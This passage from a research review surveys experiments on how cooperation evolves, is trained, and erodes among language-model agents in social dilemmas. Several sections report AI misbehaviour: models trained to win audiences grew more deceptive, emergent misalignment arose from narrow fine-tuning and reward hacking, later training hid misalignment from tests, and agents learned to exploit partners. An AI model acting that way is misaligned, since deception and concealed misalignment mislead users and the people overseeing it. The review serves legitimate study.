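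In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents chose between cheap and expensive meals. The model's trained habits had almost no room to affect the results, because it only had to carry out a strategy that the researchers had assigned, which it did with 100% accuracy. When the prompts gave no explicit values for punishment, agents that cooperate only after being punished took over by the second iteration. Higher punishment costs shifted the population to cooperative strategies. Two of these strategies earned equal payoffs, and agents kept switching between them at random, as in neutral drift.

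### Advice passed down through generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents play a donor game for 12 rounds. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, half of the agents can give away some of their units, and each recipient gets twice what its donor gave. The agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner again, so direct reciprocity is impossible. But a donor can see what its recipient gave in the previous round, what that agent's recipient had given the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

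The six most successful agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own modified strategies. Each model was tested in five runs of ten generations. If all donors gave everything, agents would end the game with an average of 30,720 units, compared with 10 if nobody gave anything.

Only in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did average resources rise reliably over the generations. GPT-4o's average final resources fell in all five runs. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved at first and then went through what Vallinder and Hughes call a "cooperation crash".

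Two of Claude's five runs failed to develop cooperation. They had the lowest average donations in the first generation, 44% and 47%, while the three successful runs began at 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may need to start above some threshold. With only five runs, however, the two failures would have the lowest starting values one time in ten even if starting levels had no effect.

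Agents were told to maximise their own units and that the best-performing half would survive, so their cooperation did not come from instructions. It could have come from the models' training or from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model adds some generosity each time it rewrites a strategy, donations will rise even if the survivors are chosen at random.

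There is little direct evidence that selection raised donations. In Claude's best run, the survivors grew more generous in six of ten generations, which is close to what coin tosses would produce. In GPT-4o's best run, they grew more generous in two. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different game by adding a condition without selection, where any lasting trend must come from the way models rewrite the text. Its agents also do not know the rules of the market, so they cannot plan for selection.

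Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. With this option, Claude populations became richer, GPT-4o populations changed little and Gemini populations became much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. If the last figure covers all five runs, it amounts to about four punishments in 7,200 encounters. So few punishments can hardly have made Claude agents more generous. The prompt's mention of punishment may have done so, or the five new runs may have happened to start better.

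Information about other agents' past behaviour had a clearer effect. When donors saw only one previous donation instead of three, cooperation rose less among Claude agents, and the small improvement among Gemini agents disappeared. A donor that knows only that its recipient refused to help cannot tell whether the recipient was selfish or was punishing a selfish partner.

The written strategies also became more complicated. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation donated up to 89% of its units, depending on what others had given, but still donated about a quarter to a recipient that had given nothing. Its response to selfish recipients matters only while the population contains some, so drift could remove that response, just as drift could remove the selective donors in Saavedra and colleagues' model.

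### Strategies that models write in advance

A language model that chooses each move separately may misread the history of the game. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma before play began. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the same method to four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

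Each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and translates them into computer code. The agents then play matches of 1,000 rounds with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. An agent inherits only an attitude, and in each match it plays a random strategy from the 25 written for that attitude. A Moran process runs on a population of 12 agents until all of them have the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the process 500 times for each condition.

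In *Not a Monolith* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar tested four Chinese models in the same way, except that GPT-5.4 Mini translated all their strategies into code, so differences between these models could not come from their coding ability. The table shows how often populations became entirely aggressive with the standard prompt. The figures for ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from the 2025 study.

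| Model that wrote the strategies | One third aggressive at the start | Same, with 10% of moves reversed | Two thirds aggressive at the start | Same, with 10% of moves reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
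| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |
| Neutral drift | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

When agents made no mistakes, selection worked against aggressive agents in every case, though only barely for ChatGPT-4o when aggressive agents started in the majority. The starting populations help explain this, because each included at least four agents that were not aggressive. In matches of 1,000 rounds, even two tit-for-tat players do better than the ten defectors around them, so these populations skipped the hardest step of the basic cycle.

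Mistakes removed much of this advantage, and with several models, aggressive agents then won more often than they would by drift alone. Two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 points per round in a long match with mistakes, and strategies that never forgive would do even worse against their own kind. Newer models did not prove more resistant to mistakes. Zúñiga Bolívar found a smaller fall in cooperative outcomes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant.

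Zúñiga Bolívar measures cooperative bias by counting the combinations of model and prompt in which the cooperative attitude wins more runs than either of the others. It did so in ten of twelve combinations in the first study and six of twelve in the second. However, cooperative and neutral agents usually cooperate with each other in every round and earn the same 3 points. Once the aggressive agents are gone, which of the two attitudes takes over depends on drift.

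With Claude Sonnet 4.6, each won about 49% of runs. The frequency of aggressive victories is a better measure than the count because it is less sensitive to the choice of translator. When a different model translated a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, the count rose from six to nine, while the frequency of aggressive victories changed by at most four percentage points for any model with the standard prompt.

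By that measure, the Chinese models differed more from one another than from the Western ones. With equal starting numbers and no mistakes, an average of 5% of runs in each group ended with aggressive populations. Zúñiga Bolívar found significant differences in four of the six pairs of Chinese models, with DeepSeek and GLM more susceptible to aggressive takeovers than Qwen and Kimi.

Cooperation may have won partly because the models wrote weak aggressive strategies. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, its aggressive agents' average payoff rose from 61% to 91% of its cooperative agents' payoff. Runs that began with equal numbers of aggressive and cooperative agents then ended with aggressive populations 23% of the time, up from 2%. For runs that began with an aggressive majority, the share rose from 12% to 59%. A model's reluctance or inability to exploit others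 therefore protects cooperation only until someone introduces strategies that exploit others more effectively.

### Larger groups of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved from pairs to groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies with a collective instruction and 512 with a selfish one for each of three games, or 9,216 strategies in total. The researchers used four synonyms for each instruction, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the collective one, to avoid depending on a single word.

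All games last 20 rounds, a number that the strategies can use, and players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round:

- In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally among its members, whether they contributed or not.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the group contributes, and each contributor gives up 1 point.
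- In the common resource game, a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator from a stock that regrows. If everyone defects in the same round, the stock never recovers.

Each of the 512 simulated users chooses a model and an instruction for their assistant. In every generation, the assistants play four games in groups of either 4 or 64. Users then copy one another's choices by pairwise comparison. Payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the selection strength β is 1, which makes selection moderate. The model and the instruction each have a 0.25% chance of mutating. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the last 100 generations.

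The next table shows the results. Welfare is scaled from the lowest total payoff a group can earn to the highest. The last column, calculated from the rules, gives the welfare of a group that always defects.

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective instruction | Welfare | Welfare if everyone defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | 0% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | 14% |
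| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | 0% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | 24% |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | 0% |

Selfish instructions dominated in groups of 64, and welfare was low in all three games. In the collective risk game, it was about as low as under universal defection. Welfare was much higher in groups of four, but selection still seldom favoured the collective instruction. Mutation alone would leave half of all users with that instruction. Selection pushed its share below half in the public goods and collective risk games and only slightly above half in the common resource game.

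High welfare in small groups therefore depended on how models responded to a selfish instruction. Gemini's selfish strategies often opened with cooperation, and groups made up only of these strategies still did well in the public goods game. GPT's selfish strategies earned close to the minimum when they played one another. In the common resource game with groups of four, stronger selection (β = 4) cut the share of collective instructions from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94% because 87% of users now had selfish Gemini assistants, which still cooperated enough to keep welfare high.

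Such habits did not protect large groups. In the common resource game, groups of 64 Gemini agents reached only half of the possible welfare even when every agent had a collective instruction. After selection, the most common choice was a selfish GPT assistant, used by 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. A group of four may consist entirely of collective agents by chance, earn high payoffs and attract imitators. If 90% of users had collective instructions, 66% of groups of four would be entirely collective, but only 0.12% of groups of 64 would be. However, one of their checks suggests that lucky groups were not the main cause. The results hardly changed when each assistant played 16 games per generation instead of four, even though the extra games should have reduced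 the effect of luck in group composition.

Another explanation is that individual incentives in these games change with group size. A contributor to the public good gets back half a point in a group of four and 0.03 points in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing nearly doubles. In the collective risk game, if the others contribute half the time, one more contribution decides the outcome 37.5% of the time in a group of four and about 10% of the time in a group of 64. When everyone else cooperates, a single defector reduces the next round's common stock by 16% in a group of four and by less than 1% in a group of 64. In large groups, agents lose less by defecting, and the other agents have more difficulty noticing and responding to it.

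### Group size and population size

A larger population can have the opposite effect. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, kept groups at six players and varied only the size of the population they drew them from. In their version of the collective risk game, each player has 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the contributions add up to less than 120, all players lose their remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

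Huynh and colleagues had five models play together in every possible pair and used the measured payoffs to calculate which of them imitation would favour in the long run. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last. At p = 0.9, the models that selection favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share.

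Suppose, for example, that one Qwen agent plays with five Gemini agents at p = 0.9 and withholds the last 2 units. The group ends up with 118, just below the target. Qwen has 22 units left and each Gemini agent has 20, but they keep them only 10% of the time, so their expected payoffs are 2.2 and 2.0. In a population of six, Qwen therefore earns more than the Gemini agents, even though it made the group miss the target. In a population of 30, most Gemini agents are in other groups and keep their 20 units, so Gemini agents average about 16.9 while Qwen still gets 2.2.

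By the same calculation, Gemini agents would already average 5 in a group of seven. Huynh and colleagues found that the favoured model changed at seven or eight agents. This result held under stronger selection, but not under weak selection or when they removed one of the candidate models.

Huynh and colleagues also mention *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, a 2026 study by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues. By their account, prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial. Wang and colleagues found a similar result for evolved reward networks.

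### When behaviour does not follow the payoffs

Imitation favours whichever model earns more, but the models may not adjust their behaviour to the payoffs. In Huynh and colleagues' game, if all players care only about their expected payoff, a group does best by contributing nothing when the risk p is below one half and exactly the target when p is above one half. Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which reduced their own payoff and helped nobody.

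This default depended partly on the instructions. The original prompt did not state the player's goal. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing at zero risk, but they still contributed their full share at a risk of 10%, where contributing nothing had a higher expected payoff. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to a full share at high risk. Several models could correctly state which choice had the higher expected payoff, but their contributions hardly changed with the answer.

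A habit of this kind does not help an agent resist exploitation, although it can look robust because it persists when cooperation does not pay. In mixed groups, most models contributed less as the number of overly generous Grok 4.20 agents increased, and every other model earned more than Grok when grouped with it.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by factors between 0.01 and 1,000. This leaves the game's incentives unchanged, so behaviour should not change either. Five models played 10,000 games against copies of themselves in five languages. Depending on the factor, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 37% to 45%.

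In an evolving population with a fixed β, larger payoffs mean stronger selection. Han and colleagues calculated that ALLD would become more common in such a population as payoffs grew, and would almost take over at the largest ones. The five language models, taken together, cooperated more with larger payoffs, mainly because of Grok and GPT. This does not contradict evolutionary theory about which strategies would spread, because the models were never under selection. The experiment measured how fixed agents reacted to different payoffs in a prompt.

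The same experiment shows that instructing agents to cooperate can be unreliable. Han and colleagues told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Qwen3-235B and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish, at both large and small payoffs, and all five models did so at the two smallest payoff scales. The prompt described payoffs as penalties to minimise, and the researchers could not identify the cause of the reversal. An evolutionary experiment that copies such instructions selects for their effects, which may be the opposite of what the wording suggests.

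### Whether any of these populations could go through a cycle

A decline in cooperation is only part of a cycle. To show the whole cycle, a simulation must run long enough, which Fogel's early simulations did not, and its agents must be able to inherit the loss of retaliation. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports that cooperation persisted "long-term" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks, with prompts in English, French and Hindi, but its runs lasted only 100 generations. The table compares it with the experiments above that simulate selection over time.

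| Experiment | What agents inherit | Population | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | 12 | 10 generations |
| *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* | Prompts | 50 | 100 generations |
| Zúñiga Bolívar (both studies) | An attitude | 12 | Until one attitude takes over |
| Willis and colleagues (2026) | A model and an instruction | 512 | 2,000 generations |

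Under the Wright-Fisher process, a neutral mutant that takes over needs about 24 generations in a population of 12 and about 100 in a population of 50. The first two experiments in the table were therefore too short to show repeated cycles driven by drift. The rise and crash in some of the Gemini runs resemble part of a cycle, but ten generations leave little time for a recovery. Vallinder and Hughes also did not establish what caused the crashes.

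Zúñiga Bolívar's populations cannot go through a cycle because nothing mutates, so an attitude that has disappeared never returns. Retaliation cannot disappear within the cooperative attitude either, since its agents keep drawing from the same 25 strategies. If most of these strategies retaliate at the start, most will still retaliate at the end, however long the population has gone without meeting an aggressor.

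The 2026 simulations by Willis and colleagues include mutation and run for 2,000 generations, long enough for a neutral choice to spread through 512 users. But individual strategies are not inherited here either. A user who copies another user's model and instruction gets a new strategy drawn at random from the fixed set of 512. The population could cycle between its six combinations of model and instruction, but averages over 100 runs would not show it, because the cycles would happen at different times in different runs. The published figures show only where the populations settled on average.

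A 300-generation experiment would cost about $300 at the price Vallinder and Hughes paid, which was $10.21 for each ten-generation run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since every new agent rewrites its strategy, variants that no longer respond to selfish recipients could appear quickly. Most earlier simulations used random mutations, but here the model's habits would influence every rewrite. Those habits could keep restoring retaliation that selection no longer maintains, or remove it faster than drift would.

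Suzuki and Arita's agents do inherit the text that determines their behaviour. In Neuroscience News' *AI Personalities Evolve in Game Theory Experiment*, Suzuki describes an instability in which other agents replaced "excessively cooperative groups". This resembles the last step of the basic cycle. The step before it is also possible in their design. If a mutation makes a personality more trusting, the model may stop retaliating after a defection but still cooperate after mutual cooperation, and the mutated text could then spread by drift.

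## Cooperation trained directly, and what later training does to it

A developer who controls an agent's training can reward cooperation directly, even if cooperating lowers the agent's score in the game, instead of relying on selection by payoff. The result depends on exactly which behavior the training rewards, especially when the partner defects, and on what developers later train the agent to do.

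### Rewards for joint welfare and against inequality

The most obvious way to train cooperation is to reward every agent with the group's total payoff. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, list several problems with this. Under this scheme, an agent's reward depends largely on what others do, so learning which of its own actions helped is difficult and gets harder as the group grows. Agents may also have no access to one another's rewards, and they adapt to the particular partners they trained with.

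Their alternative lets each agent keep its own reward but subtracts a penalty for inequality, using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and both sums run over all the others. The symbols α and β have new meanings. Now α sets how much an agent loses by earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β sets how much it loses by earning more, which they compare to guilt.

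In a single-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent that exploits a cooperator now receives 4 − 4β, which is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation if β is above one quarter. Against a defector, cooperating yields −4α and defecting yields 1. Guilt can therefore remove the temptation to exploit a cooperator, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

Hughes and colleagues tested the formula on groups of five reinforcement learners in Cleanup and Harvest, the grid games in which Wang and colleagues later evolved rewards. Players collect apples at different times, so the penalty compares the players' running totals of reward, in which older rewards count less. Agents could also fine one another. A fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target.

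Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents settled into having two members regularly remove the waste. Envy did not help there, because a fine punishes an agent without making cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, one envious agent in a group of five was enough to protect the apples, because it fined agents that picked too many. The fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

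When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared in both games. The penalty apparently works as an early warning. Picking too many apples brings an immediate gain and a much later loss, and a learner may never connect the two unless something penalizes the harmful action at once.

The two penalties also lead to different behaviour towards defectors. Envious agents punish them, whereas Hughes and colleagues describe guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt produces cooperation only if most of the group has it. In a separate two-player test, guilty agents gave away apples even when doing so could only lower their own score.

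### Moral rewards for a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the same idea to Gemma 2, a small language model with about two billion parameters. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Its prompt showed both players' last moves, called the two options "action1" and "action2", and asked for the highest possible score. The researchers then fine-tuned the model with one of four rewards:

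- the game reward: the model's own points
- the deontological reward: −3 if the model defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise
- the utilitarian reward: the model's points plus its partner's points
- the combined reward: the model's own points, minus 3 if it defects after its partner cooperated

The model lost 6 points for an answer that named neither option. The next table shows how much more the model receives in a round for cooperating than for defecting, calculated from these formulas. The differences are the same whatever the partner does in the current round.

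| Reward | If the partner cooperated last time | If the partner defected last time | Rule with the highest reward in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | −1 | −1 | ALLD |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 | Cooperate after cooperation; either move after defection |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 | ALLC |
| Combined | +2 | −1 | TFT |

The trained models largely followed these incentives. With the game reward, the model learned to defect against a tit-for-tat partner, although always cooperating would have earned it 3 points per round and always defecting little more than 1. This is probably because the reward for each move counted only that round's points.

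With the utilitarian reward, which was based on joint welfare, the model learned to cooperate essentially all the time, whatever its partner had done. This kind of unconditional cooperator lets defectors invade at the end of the basic cycle. McAvoy and colleagues' efficiency-only learners also became unconditional cooperators.

The deontological reward almost eliminated defection against cooperators. After an opponent defected, the model earned the same reward whether it cooperated or defected, just as retaliating and forgiving earn the same payoff in a population without defectors. During training, the model learned to cooperate in general, but in later tests against a random opponent, with new names for the two actions, it mostly defected after a defection.

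Only the combined reward gives an incentive to retaliate. The model trained on it rarely defected against a cooperator, but it cooperated only about half the time overall. Tit-for-tat would also produce this result, because each training episode began from a random pair of previous moves, and two tit-for-tat players who start from mutual defection defect forever.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to other games. In one, each player earns 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and nothing if they choose differently. The utilitarian model still cooperated, although this usually reduced the joint payoff it had been rewarded for. It had learned to choose a particular action, which maximised joint payoff in the training game, and did not adjust when the payoffs changed. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original action names, the model's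 behaviour changed, so part of what it had learned was tied to those names.

### Training that rewards retaliation

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that produces cooperation without making agents easy to exploit. They adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm other researchers had developed for small networks.

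Reinforcement learning normally strengthens a move in proportion to its advantage, which measures how much better the agent did after that move than it does on average. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner's advantage. If A₁ is the agent's advantage and A₂ its partner's, the credit for a move in round t is

A₁(t) + k · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where k is a positive constant and γ, a number below 1, makes older rounds count less. The bracket is positive if the agent has recently done well and negative if it has done badly.

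Suppose a cooperative move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, with k = 1 and γ = 0.9. If each of the last two rounds went 1 point better than average for the agent, the bracket is 1.71 and the move's credit is about +4.1. If each went 1 point worse than average, the credit is about −6.1. Training therefore strengthens cooperation with partners that have treated the agent well and weakens it with those that have not.

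The method needs both agents' rewards during training but not afterwards. Piche and colleagues also had agents play some training games against stored earlier versions of themselves, to keep opponents varied. A library of fixed programs serves a similar purpose in evolutionary training.

In three two-player games, the resulting agents achieved high joint payoffs and punished greedy partners. Piche and colleagues then froze one of these agents and trained another against it to maximize its own reward. The second agent learned to cooperate more rather than exploit the first, as selfish learners did with fair partners in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations. This is good evidence that the frozen agent resists exploitation, but it doesn't show whether the agent's cooperation would survive further training of its own.

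Training some agents directly to cooperate can also increase cooperation among untrained agents. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-14B to cooperate and then placing copies of it among unmodified agents in a public goods game. The unmodified agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 with no trained agents to 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four. The fine-tuning did not measurably reduce the model's ability. The original and fine-tuned models' scores differed by one item on 1,319 mathematics problems, and both models solved 83 of 164 programming tasks.

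### Later training for the agent's own payoff

Piche and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment. They used standard reinforcement learning to train several initially cooperative open-weight language models, with each agent maximising its own reward. They removed all mention of the prisoner's dilemma and labelled the moves A and B so that the models could not recall advice about a famous game. In all three games, average rewards converged to the level of greedy play. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training.

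This experiment directly tests whether cooperation erodes. It shows that starting with good habits does not keep a model cooperative when later training rewards only its own payoff. However, those habits came from human text and general training, not from a reward for cooperation.

Tennant and colleagues rewarded the model for its own points for 500 episodes, then switched to one of the moral rewards for another 500. The model became more cooperative, and in later tests it behaved much like models trained on the moral reward from the beginning. If 500 episodes can replace a selfish strategy, a similar amount of selfish training might replace a moral one, but they did not test this.

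### Instruction training and reasoning

Most later training doesn't involve games. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then usually optimise it for human preferences or other rewards. *Coopshift* compares these three stages in seven model lines. Its earlier results showed that cooperation in single-round decisions can rise from one stage to the next. In repeated games, models from the later stages cooperated less.

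Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. Across six games, the longer history reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples, and 11 points after preference or reward training. In a three-player donation game with the longer history, average cooperation was about 54% for base models, 14% after fine-tuning, and 10% after preference or reward training.

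Later training reduced cooperation even though its purpose had nothing to do with the prisoner's dilemma. But it may not have destroyed a cooperative disposition. The base models' 54% cooperation rate hardly changed when the benefit of cooperating fell by more than half, so many of these models may have been choosing almost at random. The prompts also included an instruction to pursue long-run payoff, which models trained to follow instructions may have followed more closely.

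The effect of a longer history varies by model. In the prisoner's dilemma games of *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one previous round and 25% when it could see 80. Three other models almost always cooperated at every history length. Each model played against copies of itself, so those three almost never faced a defection, and their high cooperation rates don't show whether they would retaliate.

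Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, may cooperate less than other models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally, so with all seven agents in one group, a contributor got back 0.23 of each token. Agents also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not.

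| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |

Every reasoning model in the study contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. OpenAI's o1-mini often justified contributing nothing by pointing out that this maximised its own payoff. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, which does not fit the simple explanation that reasoning reduces cooperation. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from only one run each.

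Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues measured cooperation itself, but they compared finished models that differ in many ways besides reasoning, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025. *CoopEval* reports that more recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas whether or not they reason first, so turning off visible reasoning does not restore cooperation.

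The more cooperative models also relied little on punishment. People in a similar experiment punished about 1.7 times for every reward they gave. Llama-3.3-70B punished about once for every 17 rewards, and GPT-4o did not punish at all. These groups contained no free riders, so their success doesn't show how they would respond to one.

### Training to win an audience

Companies rarely train models to win matrix games, but they have reasons to train them to sell products or attract attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this kind of training makes models less honest. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas who compared two messages at a time, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred.

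The procedure resembles selection by payoff. The model produces variants, the audience chooses between them, and training makes the winning variant more likely. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows this version's results, with GPT-4o judging whether a message was deceptive.

| Task and model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
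|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to remain truthful. In one example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also became more common in both models. The gains extended beyond simulated customers to human participants, who favoured the trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

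The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. El and Zou report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. They report it alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but in their detailed results that gain came from the first version of the training, where deception rose by 5.7%. The largest increase, from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts, is more substantial.

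El and Zou measured honesty, not cooperation. The two are related, because a seller that deceives customers gains at their expense. But a model could become more deceptive towards customers without becoming less cooperative in a repeated game.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

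Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty then raised the honesty score above its original level, but at least a fifth of the answers remained misaligned.

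The effect can occur even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites cases in which it followed from reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a loophole, and from rewards with no harmful content. It also cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the effect occurs because a broad change in behaviour is easier for training to find than a narrow one.

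Further training with harmless data may not undo the damage. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues found that such training could hide emergent misalignment from general tests, even though it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data. Similarly, the ordinary behaviour of a cooperative population does not reveal that it has lost its retaliators.

These experiments concern harmful answers and honesty, so they are only indirect evidence about cooperation. They do show that a disposition can change even if later training never rewards or penalises it directly.

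### Why training differs from drift

A trained model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so unlike an evolving population, it cannot lose unused responses by drift between updates.

Gradient-based training also treats unused responses differently. If a weight affects only situations that never occur in training, the training signal does not change it. A network with separate weights for retaliating against defectors could therefore keep that response through any amount of training among cooperators, unless the method also shrinks unused weights, as some do.

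But each weight usually affects behavior in many situations. If the small example network from the section on evolved networks were trained among cooperators, it would become more forgiving as a side effect, so it could lose its ability to retaliate even if it never met a defector.

Later training that rewards defection works faster, but its speed depends on how often the model already cooperates. Suppose a model cooperates with probability p and defecting earns Δ more points than cooperating. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the log-odds of cooperating, ln[p/(1 − p)], fall at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)Δ. This rate is low when p is close to 1, because the model rarely defects and so rarely receives the higher reward.

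| Cooperation at the start | Relative training time until cooperation falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13 |
| 99% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 1,013 |

Making accidental defections ten times rarer makes cooperation last about ten times as long. A model that never defected would stay cooperative, just as a population of cooperators does until a mutant appears. The rarity of defection protects cooperation only when the model learns from its own moves. If developers fine-tune it on examples of defection that someone else wrote, it can learn to defect without first defecting by accident.

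Developers can also penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour. With a standard penalty of strength κ, training in this simple case multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp(−Δ/κ) and then stops. If Δ is 1, a model that began at 99% cooperation ends at 97% when κ is 1 and at 40% when κ is 0.2. A stronger penalty preserves more of the old behaviour but makes a new task harder to learn. Consistent with this trade-off, El and Zou cite a finding by Kaczér and colleagues that such penalties reduced emergent misalignment but lowered performance.

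### The dispute over evolved and trained niceness

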